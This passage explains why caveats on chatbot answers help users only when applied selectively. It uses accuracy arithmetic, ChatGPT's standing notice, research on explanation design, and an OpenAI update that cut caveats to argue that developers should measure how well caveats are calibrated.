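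A hedge, unlike an abstention, still gives the user the name, but it loses its value if the model attaches it to every answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 87 are right. If it adds "this may be wrong" to all of them, an answer with the warning is 87% likely to be right, the same as without it. Suppose instead that the model warns about only 20 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Those 20 are 50% likely to be right, and the other 80 are 96% likely to be. The user then knows which answers to check and can reasonably skip most of the checking.

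ChatGPT's standing notice that users should check important facts is a warning of the first kind. It can help someone who has never heard that chatbots make mistakes, but it doesn't show whether Sugeno's name needs checking more than the capital of Mongolia. Regular users have good reason to stop reading it. Similarly, when hospital monitors sound all day for harmless reasons, staff are more likely to miss the important alarms.

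Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that people given a complex explanation may ignore it, or may trust the system too much simply because it gave one. They suggest keeping the main answer short and letting users open the evidence behind it. They also suggest visual markers to distinguish statements based on peer-reviewed consensus from those put together from blogs. A similar marker could show whether the model recalled a name or read it on a page, although the system would first need a way to determine which.

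Companies have a commercial reason to remove caveats. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its GPT-5.3 Instant update reduced unnecessary caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrasing in response to user feedback. That is an improvement if the removed caveats were the kind that appeared on every answer. But users notice annoying caveats and seldom find out when a missing one would have saved them from an error, so their feedback is a poor guide to which caveats to keep. A developer could measure how much more often answers without caveats are right than answers with them, before and after such an update. If that gap shrinks, the update has removed useful caveats as well as unnecessary ones.
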